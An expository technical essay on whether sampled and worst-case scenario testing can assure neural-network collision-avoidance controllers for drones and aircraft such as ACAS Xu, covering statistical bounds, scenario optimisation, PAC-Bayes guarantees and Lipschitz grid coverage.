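# Can sampled worst-case scenarios assure learned drone collision-avoidance controllers, and how much coverage would that take?

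## Learned collision avoidance and three meanings of "safe"

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. Airspace design and flight planning come first, followed by air traffic controllers or pilots looking out of the window. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the last layer as a system that acts on its own assessment of the traffic, mostly in the final minute before a predicted impact. A drone has no pilot on board to look out, and a small one flying through a wood or a building must avoid branches and walls as well as other aircraft.

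For both jobs, engineers have begun to replace hand-written rules and planning software with neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers set by training on examples or in simulated flight. Nobody can tell from those numbers what a network will do in a given situation, so the argument for its safety usually rests on testing it in simulation on a finite list of situations, some of them picked because they look like the worst. What these tests prove depends on the meaning of "safe", which people in the field use for at least three different claims.

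### Two families of controller

One family of controllers is designed to avoid other aircraft. The aircraft that carries the controller is the ownship, and the one it must avoid is the intruder. The controller receives a few numbers describing their relative position and motion and returns an advisory, which is one of a small set of instructions: turn left or right, climb or descend, gently or hard, or do nothing. A remote pilot or an autopilot carries out the advisory.

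The other family flies small quadrotors (drones with four rotors) among obstacles. Classic software builds a map from camera or laser measurements, plans a path through it and then steers along that path. Each stage adds error and delay, which matter most at high speed. A learned policy, a function from observations to actions, skips some or all of these stages. The six-layer network in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns depth images directly into thrust and rotation-rate commands, and has flown a drone through dense forest at up to 7.5 metres per second. The policy in *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) has about 2.2 million parameters and turns a forward depth image into a thrust and a heading. The network in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse lidar, a laser range-finder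 that measures distance in 36 directions at four elevations. It outputs a desired velocity, which a conventional controller carries out.

For testing, the main difference between the families is the number of inputs. An advisory network may have five. Zhang and colleagues' policy has 144 range readings plus 13 numbers for the drone's own motion and goal, and a depth image has far more. Checking every combination of inputs is conceivable when there are five but infeasible for a depth image.

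### ACAS Xu, from table to networks

The most studied member of the advisory family is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing avoidance rules. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a penalty for each outcome. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, which discourages needless alarms.

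Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of collision. For each state one step before that moment, a computer calculates the cost of each advisory by averaging the costs of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the result. It then uses the lowest cost for each state to repeat the calculation one step earlier, until every state has an entry. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

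Even the original table does not guarantee that every encounter ends without a collision. This procedure minimises an expected cost, so the table can allow a rare collision if that means fewer alarms elsewhere. In some states, no advisory helps. Katz and colleagues show a region in a simplified vertical version of the logic where the best action is to do nothing although a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would be enough to avoid it.

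Seven variables describe a state in the horizontal version: the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it where its values vary smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five numbers each, or a little over 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need something below about 120 MB, so Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network with roughly 600,000 parameters to reproduce the numbers in the table.

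A network trained on ordinary squared error kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score and a tiny error swaps them. Julian and colleagues raised the share to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. The network also took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so they split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of them runs at a time, and two aircraft at the same altitude involve just five of the 45.

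*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) gives the size of the compressed system as 5 MB, while *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of such networks, gives it as less than 3 MB. Both figures are consistent with about 600,000 parameters, at eight bytes each for the 5 MB figure and four bytes each for the smaller one.

These networks are a research prototype, not the fielded system. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published a performance standard for ACAS Xu, *ED-275 Vol. I*, in 2020. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) states that the logic used in operation is the exact tables, and compares five of the 45 networks with them. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the tables give clear of conflict, but in only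 57–70% of states where they call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of table, because the networks were trained on a table of 120 million states and compared with tables of about 450 million. A fault found in the networks does not establish a fault in the operational tables, which would have to be checked separately.

### Scenarios, and what counts as a failure

A scenario is one complete test situation: the starting positions and speeds, everything the other aircraft or obstacles do, and disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. For a given controller and simulator, a scenario determines the whole flight, including the smallest separation. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios a safety claim is meant to cover.

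Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, defined the space of scenarios by the ranges used to train the ACAS Xu networks. The aircraft are up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder flies at up to 1,200 feet per second, and every angle is allowed. They also assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the ownship follows advisories immediately. A few numbers are then enough to describe a scenario, but there are still infinitely many scenarios because each number varies continuously.

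If the intruder doesn't have to fly straight, the space of scenarios becomes much larger and includes some in which no controller could avoid a collision. Sheikhi and Bak point out that an intruder that is faster than the ownship and turns towards it at every step will hit it. It is reasonable to exclude such cases, as long as whoever makes the safety claim says so.

A related term is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, such as speeds, altitudes, light and kinds of obstacle. It narrows the scenario space but doesn't fully determine each scenario, since two flights under the same listed conditions can differ in what the intruder does. The list is also hard to write for policies that work from cameras or lidar. In *OmniRisk* (2026), a quadrotor had to dodge a tennis ball, a plush toy and a foam basketball thrown at it.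 The basketball gave the lowest success rates, 86% indoors and 82% outdoors, because it reflected weakly and tracking dropped out. A test plan that varied only the size, speed and number of obstacles would have missed this.

When aircraft must avoid each other, failure usually means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder around an aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten breaches of this cylinder is an actual collision. Researchers have proposed smaller cylinders for small drones. When a drone flies among obstacles, failure normally means hitting one.

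These meanings of "safe" make sense only in closed loop, with the controller and aircraft simulated or analysed together over time. An open-loop statement concerns a single decision of the network, for example that it commands a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy that statement and still not prevent a collision, because it may reverse the turn three seconds later or the ownship may respond too slowly.

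### Three claims

Let *S* be the scenario space and *d*(*s*) the smallest separation in scenario *s*, measured so that a flight fails when *d*(*s*) is at or below a limit *r*. "The controller is safe" can mean any of the following.

1. The universal claim: no scenario in the space fails. In symbols, *d*(*s*) > *r* for every *s* in *S*.
2. The probabilistic claim: a random scenario fails with at most a stated probability. If *s* comes from a distribution *D*, then P(*d*(*s*) ≤ *r*) ≤ ε. The probability on the left is the violation probability.
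3. The comparative claim: the system lowers the risk of collision on average. The risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it over the same encounters, is below 1.

The universal claim needs no distribution, and it implies the probabilistic one with ε = 0 for every distribution on *S*. The other two depend on *D*, and neither implies the other. For example, a system that fails in one encounter in 10,000 increases the risk if the same aircraft would have collided in only one in 100,000 without it. A system that halves a 10% risk has a risk ratio of 0.5 but still fails in one encounter in 20.

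Most published results concern the probabilistic or the comparative claim, whatever their titles suggest. "Safe" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper refers to a training constraint that keeps the expected average cost per step under a limit, where the cost combines collisions with flying too close. A policy can meet that limit and still crash in some forests. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a policy running entirely on the drone completed 14 of 17 flights through three indoor obstacle courses without contact. In the simulated trials in *OmniRisk*, the success rate fell from 100% with one obstacle at 2 metres per second to 84% with six at 10 metres per second, with 50 trials for each setting. Azad and colleagues compared their policy with an existing one over 2,304 simulated flights each. Theirs had 65%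 fewer collisions, although the existing policy did as well or better in a few of the 18 test configurations.

The ACAS Xu networks had the largest simulated test. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues found a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final set of networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. If all encounters count equally, the networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, out of nearly 1,500, so "no worse than the table" seems a better reading than "safer". Julian and colleagues also write that simulating even millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all states.

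A controller can have a low violation probability and a low risk ratio even though the universal claim is false. Suppose the scenario space consists of 10,000 equally likely encounters, 100 of which end in a near mid-air collision if the ownship does nothing. A controller resolves all 100, but in one of the other 9,900, where the two aircraft would have passed each other safely, it turns the ownship into the intruder's path and causes a near mid-air collision. The violation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the risk ratio is 0.01, but the universal claim is false because of the collision the controller caused. Bak and Tran found a real case of this kind in the ACAS Xu networks, a tail chase in which the system turned an ownship that was already moving clear back into danger.

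Requiring a universal claim is arguably too strict. The invented controller prevents 100 near-collisions for each one it causes, so refusing to fly it would leave the skies more dangerous, and aviation authorities have accepted the risk ratio internationally as a safety measure. But this argument depends on the distribution of encounters. If traffic patterns shift so that the one bad encounter becomes common, or if somebody sets it up on purpose, the probability and risk ratio measured in the tests no longer apply. A universal claim would still hold, as long as the new traffic stayed inside the scenario space.

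### The sampled worst case is an optimist

Suppose a tester now runs 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters, picked at random without repeats. With a chance of 90% the bad one is not among them, and the smallest separation on record is a near miss at worst. The true worst case is the scenario in the whole space with the smallest separation, whether or not anyone has run it. The sampled worst case is the worst result among the scenarios actually run. For any tested set *T* inside *S*,

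min over *T* of *d*(*s*) ≥ min over *S* of *d*(*s*).

The inequality is trivial, but it causes most of the difficulty of assurance by testing. An estimated failure rate can be too high or too low by chance, whereas the sampled minimum can only match the true minimum or make the controller look safer than it is. More tests can lower the sampled minimum but never raise it. Picking hard scenarios, by hand or with a search program, usually lowers it faster, but the results alone do not show how much lower the true minimum is, even if the scenarios are called "worst cases".

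The same thing happens inside a single flight. Bak and Tran, to keep their analysis simple, check for a near mid-air collision once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at the top speeds in their range close at 2,400 feet per second, and the intruder crosses the full 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in less than half a second, possibly between two checks. They note that known techniques can extend the analysis to continuous time. (Errors in the simulator are a separate matter and can go either way: one that exaggerates the wind may produce a worst case that no real flight would match.)

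Test results alone cannot close the gap, and each kind of evidence adds something different. Random samples from a stated distribution support the probabilistic claim for that distribution. A grid of scenarios can support the universal claim if there is also a bound on how much the separation changes between neighbouring grid points. Exhaustive computer analysis also addresses the universal claim, but for a mathematical model of the aircraft and the intruder, with assumptions such as Bak and Tran's straight flight and perfect sensors. Fixed test sets and automated searches for failures can refute the universal claim with a single counterexample but cannot establish it, however many tests pass. Flight records and encounters simulated from models of real traffic mainly support the comparative claim. Coverage audits check whether the tests match the space or distribution specified in a claim,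 but do not directly establish any of the three claims. Run-time checks, which recognise unfamiliar situations or override the network's commands, change the system, so the claim has to hold for the network and its safeguard together.

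## What randomly drawn scenarios prove

Random tests are the simplest to analyse. A tester draws scenarios from a stated distribution *D*, runs each in closed loop and counts the failures. The analysis uses only that count, so it applies to any controller, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

### A clean record

Let *p* be the controller's true violation probability under *D*. One random run passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is above some limit ε, the probability of a clean record is therefore below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester chooses *N* so that this is at most a small number β and, if every run passes, concludes with confidence 1 − β that *p* is at most ε. The number of runs this takes is

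*N* ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3. So if *N* runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the violation probability is below about 3/*N*.

The 95% means that a controller worse than ε would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular controller has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how common bad controllers were to begin with.

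| Violation probability to rule out | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99.9% confidence | Computing time, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 6,905 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 347 days |

The last column assumes one processor and 0.01 seconds per run, the time that *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) reports for a simple simulated robot steering between cylinders. Simulators that render camera images are slower, though the runs can be spread over many machines. Raising the confidence adds few runs, because *N* grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but making ε 1,000 times smaller takes 1,000 times as many runs. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects the average afterwards, can reduce the number. Much the same arithmetic applies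 to failure-free flight hours, but each run costs far more.

### When some runs fail

If *k* of the *N* runs fail, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, that is, the solution of

Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. The lower end is the value at which *k* or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. An interval built this way contains the true *p* at least 95% of the time, for any *N* and any *p*, which the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" does not achieve when failures are rare.

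A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. The limit is then about 4.7/*N* after one failure, 6.3/*N* after two and 10.5/*N* after five. Showing that the violation probability is below one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs if one fails, compared with 3,000 with no failures.

Small trials leave wide intervals. The event-camera policy completed 14 of 17 indoor flights without contact, so its failure rate is somewhere between 4% and 43%, if those flights count as random draws. Julian and colleagues' ten million simulated encounters give a much narrower interval. The networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions, which puts their rate between 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.53 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The table's rate of 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ lies well inside that interval.

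### The sampled worst case is a quantile

Suppose the tester records the smallest separation in each of *N* runs, and the lowest of these values is *w*. If the tester draws one more scenario from the same distribution, each of the *N* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the new run's smallest separation falls below *w* with probability at most 1/(*N* + 1). This probability is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn.

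The zero-failure bound gives a confidence level for *w*, the smallest separation in the sample. Consider the separation threshold that marks off the worst fraction ε of scenarios. The probability that all N sampled runs stay above this threshold is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Otherwise, *w* is at or below the threshold, and at most a fraction ε of scenarios can come closer than *w*. So, with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, *w* is a lower bound on a quantile of the separation, but not on the minimum.

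Suppose the smallest separation in 2,995 random encounters is 620 feet. With 95% confidence, at most one new encounter in 1,000 will be closer than that. This result puts no limit on how small the separation could be in those rare encounters, so it could be 610 feet or zero. Ruling out zero separation requires knowing how quickly separation can change between neighbouring scenarios, which is the basis of bounds from evenly spaced scenarios.

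The quantile reading also requires the scenarios to be drawn at random. If a search program finds an encounter with a separation of 540 feet, that figure is a better estimate of the true worst case, but the search alone doesn't show how probable a closer encounter is. The random sample still implies that at most one encounter in 1,000 is closer than 620 feet, and hence that at most one in 1,000 is closer than 540, but the search does not lower that one-in-1,000 bound.

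### Designing the controller on the scenarios

So far, the controller was fixed before anyone drew a scenario. Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed a theory called the scenario approach for controllers that engineers design using the scenarios. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses in control. The controller has *m* adjustable numbers, called decision variables. The engineers draw *N* scenarios, and an optimiser searches for the values that minimise, say, fuel use or delay while meeting the safety requirement in all *N*. Because the resulting controller was designed to pass these scenarios, passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a controller fixed before they were drawn.

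How much weaker depends on how many of the scenarios determined the result. The theory assumes that the problem is convex. In particular, if two settings of the variables both meet the requirement in a scenario, every blend of the two must meet it as well. In a convex problem with *m* variables and a single best solution, at most *m* scenarios determine that solution, and removing the rest would leave it unchanged. A freshly drawn scenario can defeat the design only if it would be one of those few in the enlarged set of *N* + 1, and the chance of that is at most *m*/(*N* + 1). For *m* = 1 this is the figure for the sampled worst case, because finding the largest separation that every sampled run achieves is a problem with one variable.

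With a confidence level, the result is that the violation probability of the optimised design exceeds ε with probability at most

Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *m* − 1.

Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, who use the theory to keep a simulated Boeing 747 within its limits, also give the simpler sufficient condition

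*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *m*).

The bound holds for any distribution. Samari and colleagues point out that β can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ without much effect on *N*.

The number of variables matters much more. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 weights. If engineers could tune all of them on the scenarios in a convex problem, they would need 2,000 × (3 + 13,000), or about 26 million, scenarios to show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 10⁻³. The exact sum gives about 13 million. For 10⁻⁶, the simple formula gives 26 billion. If the engineers instead train the network on any data they like, freeze it and then draw fresh scenarios, there is nothing left to optimise, so the required number no longer depends on *m*. They then need 2,995 scenarios for 10⁻³ and about 3 million for 10⁻⁶, whether the network has 13,000 weights or 13 billion. This is a strong practical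 argument for keeping training and testing separate.

### Without convexity

The 26 million figure is hypothetical because it assumes a convex problem, and tuning a neural network is not convex. Two sets of weights may both get a drone past a tree, one by going left and the other by going right, while the average of the two flies it into the trunk. Even very simple controllers can break convexity once they act repeatedly. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) consider a linear controller on a linear system. Each command changes the state, the next command depends on that state, and after a few steps the safety requirement contains products and powers of the controller's parameters. For nonlinear controllers, they tune the parameters on sampled disturbances, and the scenario problem is non-convex from the start.

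Convexity provided a limit, known in advance, on how many scenarios could determine the solution. The "wait-and-judge" versions of the theory instead count these scenarios after the optimisation, and Campi, Garatti and Ramponi extended the idea to non-convex problems. Suppose that *k* of the *N* scenarios would on their own have led to the same design. The other *N* − *k* scenarios then serve as a fresh test. A design with a violation probability above ε passes this test with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Nobody knew beforehand which *k* scenarios would matter, so one multiplies by the number of ways to pick them, C(*N*, *k*), and again by *N* because *k* itself was unknown. Setting the product equal to β and solving for ε gives the bound.

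With 10,000 scenarios and *k* = 100, the violation probability is below 5.6% at 95% confidence. For a frozen controller that completes 10,000 runs without a violation, the bound is 0.03%. The method suits network training poorly because each training scenario changes the weights a little, so there may be no small subset that would reproduce the same network. As *k* approaches *N*, the bound approaches 100%.

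*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) shows that when the uncertainty enters the requirement only as an added term, the risk of the non-convex design is never greater than that of a related convex one, so the convex bounds apply to both. A collision-avoidance network flown in closed loop generally lacks this structure, because a gust early in the flight alters every later command.

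### PAC-Bayes bounds and a drone in a net

PAC-Bayes theory offers another way to pay for tuning. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct": the result is approximately right, with high probability.) The engineers first choose a prior, a probability distribution *Q*₀ over controllers, without looking at the scenarios they will use for the bound. They then use those scenarios to choose a second distribution, *Q*, and the drone flies with a controller drawn at random from *Q*. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With confidence 1 − β,

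expected cost ≤ average cost on the *N* scenarios + √[(KL(*Q*‖*Q*₀) + ln(2√*N*/β)) / 2*N*].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *Q* has moved from *Q*₀. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, and the bound does not require convexity. Tuning loosens the bound only to the extent that it moves *Q* away from *Q*₀.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone, flying at 2 metres per second for five seconds between large cylinders in a netted area. They defined 100 simple steering rules that turn the drone away from nearby obstacles with different strengths, and gave them equal prior weight. The divergence from these prior weights cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.6, whatever the data. After 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, the bound guaranteed an average success rate of at least 88.6% with 99% confidence. The real drone then succeeded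 in 18 of 20 flights.

This agreement is weak evidence, because the Clopper–Pearson interval for 18 successes out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%. The guarantee also applies only to simulated courses, and the theorem doesn't cover the move to real flights. In addition, the drone had no onboard obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

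Unlike the steering rules, the controller in Veer and Majumdar (2020), *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, was a neural network. It used a depth image to pick one of 25 short manoeuvres for a simulated quadrotor. Veer and Majumdar trained the prior on one set of obstacle courses and computed the bound on another. With 4,000 courses in the second set, the bound on the average cost was 21.6%, and they estimated the true value as 18.4% from 5,000 new courses.

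Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, improved on this with a network of about 14,000 weights, close to the size of an ACAS Xu network. They trained 50 copies, each on its own set of 50 artificial courses, and used a further 4,480 courses only to decide how heavily to favor each copy. The bound on the cost was 16.8%, and the true cost was about 13.9%. Choosing among 50 finished networks adds at most ln 50 to the bound's divergence term, however many weights each network has. If one of the 50 never failed, a sharper form of the bound would put its violation probability below 10⁻⁶ after about 16 million runs. A single frozen network would need 3 million runs, and the hypothetical convex tuning of every weight would need 26 billion.

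The cost in these two simulated studies is the share of the course that the drone had left when it crashed, not the crash rate. Agarwal and colleagues read their bound as a guarantee that the quadrotor gets through at least 83% of new courses, but a crash during the last of the 12 manoeuvres adds a cost of only one twelfth, or 8.3%. A drone that crashed at that point on every course would comfortably satisfy the bound. The Swing experiment avoids this problem by assigning a cost of 1 to any crash, wherever it happens.

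Drawing a controller at random may also be unwelcome in a safety case, and Majumdar and colleagues list a version for deterministic controllers as future work. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) partly addresses this concern. It still samples controllers from a distribution, but uses network designs that make every one of them stable, although a stable controller can still cause a collision.

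### Learned certificates and the small region left over

Several papers from 2026 apply scenario bounds to learned safety certificates instead. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) requires this number to be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 where the system starts, and at least some large number *B* in the unsafe region. The number must also fall on average as the system moves. If these conditions hold at every state, the system reaches its goal before it reaches the unsafe region with probability at least 1 − 1/*B*. An engineer can therefore check conditions at single states instead of following whole flights.

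Kong and colleagues represent the certificate by a neural network, which they train by any convenient method. To make the problem convex, they then freeze every layer except the last and optimise that layer on randomly sampled states. The scenario theorem applies because the output is linear in the last layer's weights, and it would not apply if the other weights were also free. Judging by the reported figures, the last layers have only about 7 to 45 weights. With a million sampled states and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold except on a set with probability at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, for test systems with up to ten dimensions. The optimisation was needed in every case, because the network as first trained broke a condition in at least one sampled state.

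Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the leftover set is the weak point. They report a probability 1 − 1/*B* of 0.999 or higher for a million samples in all but one test system. That probability holds only if the conditions are also true inside the leftover set, which the theorem does not guarantee.

A region with a small volume can still be wide. If states are sampled evenly from a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the volume has sides 41% as long. Flights also do not visit states evenly. A controller that steers every flight towards the same gap between two trees will send most of them through the same few states. If those states lie in the leftover set, most flights could fail even though the set's volume is tiny. Random tests of complete flights avoid this particular problem, because the violation probability is then the share of flights that fail.

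Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) come closer to drones in *From Global to Local*, which tests a learned policy in a simulated race where it has to overtake an opponent and reach a gate first. They sample pairs of neighbouring starting states, apply the same commands to both and measure how far the two flights drift apart. They then subtract the largest sampled drift from the predicted clearances, as a safety margin, to find the states where they trust the policy. Finding that largest drift is a scenario problem with one variable. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the simple formula gives their sample size of 158, although the exact bound requires only 66.

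An ε of one in ten is very loose for a safety claim. Smith and colleagues chose it as the smallest value that kept the sampling fast enough to repeat during flight. Their theorem also seems to need more samples than they used. The formula bounds the drift at each time step separately, but the margin has to be right at all 30 steps of the simulated look-ahead at once. With one decision variable per step, the same formula gives about 740 pairs.

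*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) certifies learned policies from sampled trajectories. It tolerates some violations in the sample, and its bound depends on their number. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use scenario optimisation to check stability conditions for a network that imitates a slower planning controller. All these methods share a basic limit. Samari and colleagues note that a scenario guarantee cannot exclude rare but critical violations, and that reducing ε to zero takes infinitely many samples.

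### Independence, reuse and changing traffic

All these numbers rest on assumptions about how the scenarios came about, and the test record itself rarely shows whether they hold.

The independence assumption fails most often because testers miscount their samples. Ten flights with 1,000 control decisions each are ten samples, not 10,000, because successive moments of a flight resemble each other. The same problem arises when scenarios share inputs. If a tester builds 3,000 encounters from 30 recorded days of wind, the sample contains only 30 independent draws of wind. If some kinds of day make the controller fail regardless of traffic, 30 days without a failure show only that such days make up less than about 10% of the total.

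Scenarios built from recorded data have further limits. Zieglmeier and colleagues store their controller's past prediction errors and build each disturbance scenario by picking one at random for every time step. This avoids guessing a distribution for the noise. But no scenario can contain a single-step error larger than the largest on record, and a gust that pushes in one direction for several seconds will come up far less often than it does outdoors.

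The mathematics requires only a way to draw from the distribution, not a formula for it. But anyone using the result still needs to know whether the encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles or followed real traffic. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about PAC-Bayes bounds for robots, where the guarantee depends on the process that generated the data.

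Reusing test scenarios to select or repair a controller can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a team prepares 1,000 versions of a controller, runs them all on the same *N* scenarios and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one version with a violation probability above ε passes is at most 1,000 × (1 − ε)ᴺ. Ruling out a violation probability of 10⁻³ therefore takes about 9,900 scenarios instead of 2,995, which is still feasible. The problem is much worse if engineers repair the controller until it passes the scenarios it failed, because the number of versions they might have ended up with is then practically unlimited. In the extreme case, the controller has memorised the right response to each test scenario and does nothing sensible in any other. It would pass every test even though its violation probability could be close to 1.

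Testing each new version on scenarios that nobody has used before avoids this problem. Smith and colleagues do this when they try to extend the set of states where they trust the policy. They test a small region centred on the point of the set's edge nearest to the drone's current state. If a sampled flight fails, they shrink the region and draw a new batch. They claim the guarantee only for the last batch, which tests a region that was already fixed. A guarantee for the whole procedure, which they leave to future work, would have to account for repeated attempts, because each one gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass, even with fresh scenarios. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 runs, but a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. A team that expects to make 14 attempts can compensate by dividing β by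 14, which raises the number of runs per attempt from about 3,000 to about 5,600.

Finally, the guarantee requires the drone to meet the same distribution of scenarios in service as in the test. Majumdar and colleagues calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the distributions differ. In a simulation with a ground robot, they let the obstacles in service be larger than those in training, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.082 between the two distributions. With 5,000 training courses, the bound on the crash rate rose from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the actual rate on the larger obstacles was about 8%. More data would have helped only a little, because much of the increase comes from the difference between the distributions.

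The effect is far worse for rare failures. If the violation probability in the test is 10⁻⁶ and traffic then shifts by the same divergence of 0.082, the violation probability could rise to as much as about 1%, ten thousand times higher. Most shifts would not favour exactly the scenarios that fail, but an attacker's choice of scenarios might.

A more useful condition limits how much more common any kind of scenario can be in service than in the test. If that limit is ten times, the violation probability in service is at most ten times as high as in the test. Relying on this condition requires knowing both distributions well enough to compare them. For a kind of scenario that the test generator never produced, such as a second intruder or a wire across a clearing, the ratio of the two frequencies has no limit, and no number of clean runs bounds the risk it adds.

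## What a grid of scenarios proves

Random tests don't show how bad the rare, unsampled scenarios are. Determining that requires a limit, usually a Lipschitz constant, on how much the outcome can change between a tested scenario and its untested neighbours.

### The bound

Define the loss of a scenario as ℓ(*s*) = *r* − *d*(*s*), the failure limit minus the smallest separation, so that a flight fails when its loss is zero or more. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant *L*, so that for any two scenarios *s* and *t*,

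|ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*t*)| ≤ *L* × (distance from *s* to *t*).

Let δ be the dispersion of the tested set *T*, the largest distance from any scenario in the space *S* to the nearest tested one. Then

max over *S* of ℓ(*s*) ≤ max over *T* of ℓ(*s*) + *L*δ.

This follows because every scenario *s* has a tested scenario *t* within δ of it, so ℓ(*s*) ≤ ℓ(*t*) + *L*δ. Since ℓ(*t*) is at most the worst loss in the sample, ℓ(*s*) is at most that loss plus *L*δ. This bound holds for every scenario, including the true worst case.

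Now let the safety margin *m* be the smallest amount by which any tested flight stayed clear of the limit. The worst sampled loss is then −*m*. If δ is below *m*/*L*, the right-hand side is negative, so no scenario in the space fails and the universal claim holds. Samari and colleagues give the same condition for safety certificates and point out that a result from a grid involves no violation probability or confidence level, provided the system itself isn't random.

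Scenarios mix feet, degrees and feet per second, so the distance between them has to be defined. A simple way is to rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1 and take the largest difference in any single variable. If a tester divides each axis into *k* equal intervals and tests the centre of every resulting cell, the dispersion is 1/(2*k*). With straight-line distance and *n* variables, it is √*n*/(2*k*), as in a proof in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021). Either distance works, as long as *L* is defined using the same one.

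### Counting the scenarios

A grid with *k* cells per axis and *n* variables takes *k*ⁿ scenarios. Describing two aircraft that are at the same altitude and fly straight until the controller acts takes five variables: distance, bearing, relative heading and two speeds. Ten cells per axis make 10⁵ scenarios, which take 17 minutes to run at 0.01 seconds each. But over the ranges that Bak and Tran used, each cell is 6,076 feet long, 36 degrees wide in both angles and over 100 feet per second wide in both speeds. A hundred cells per axis make 10¹⁰ scenarios, which take about three years on one processor.

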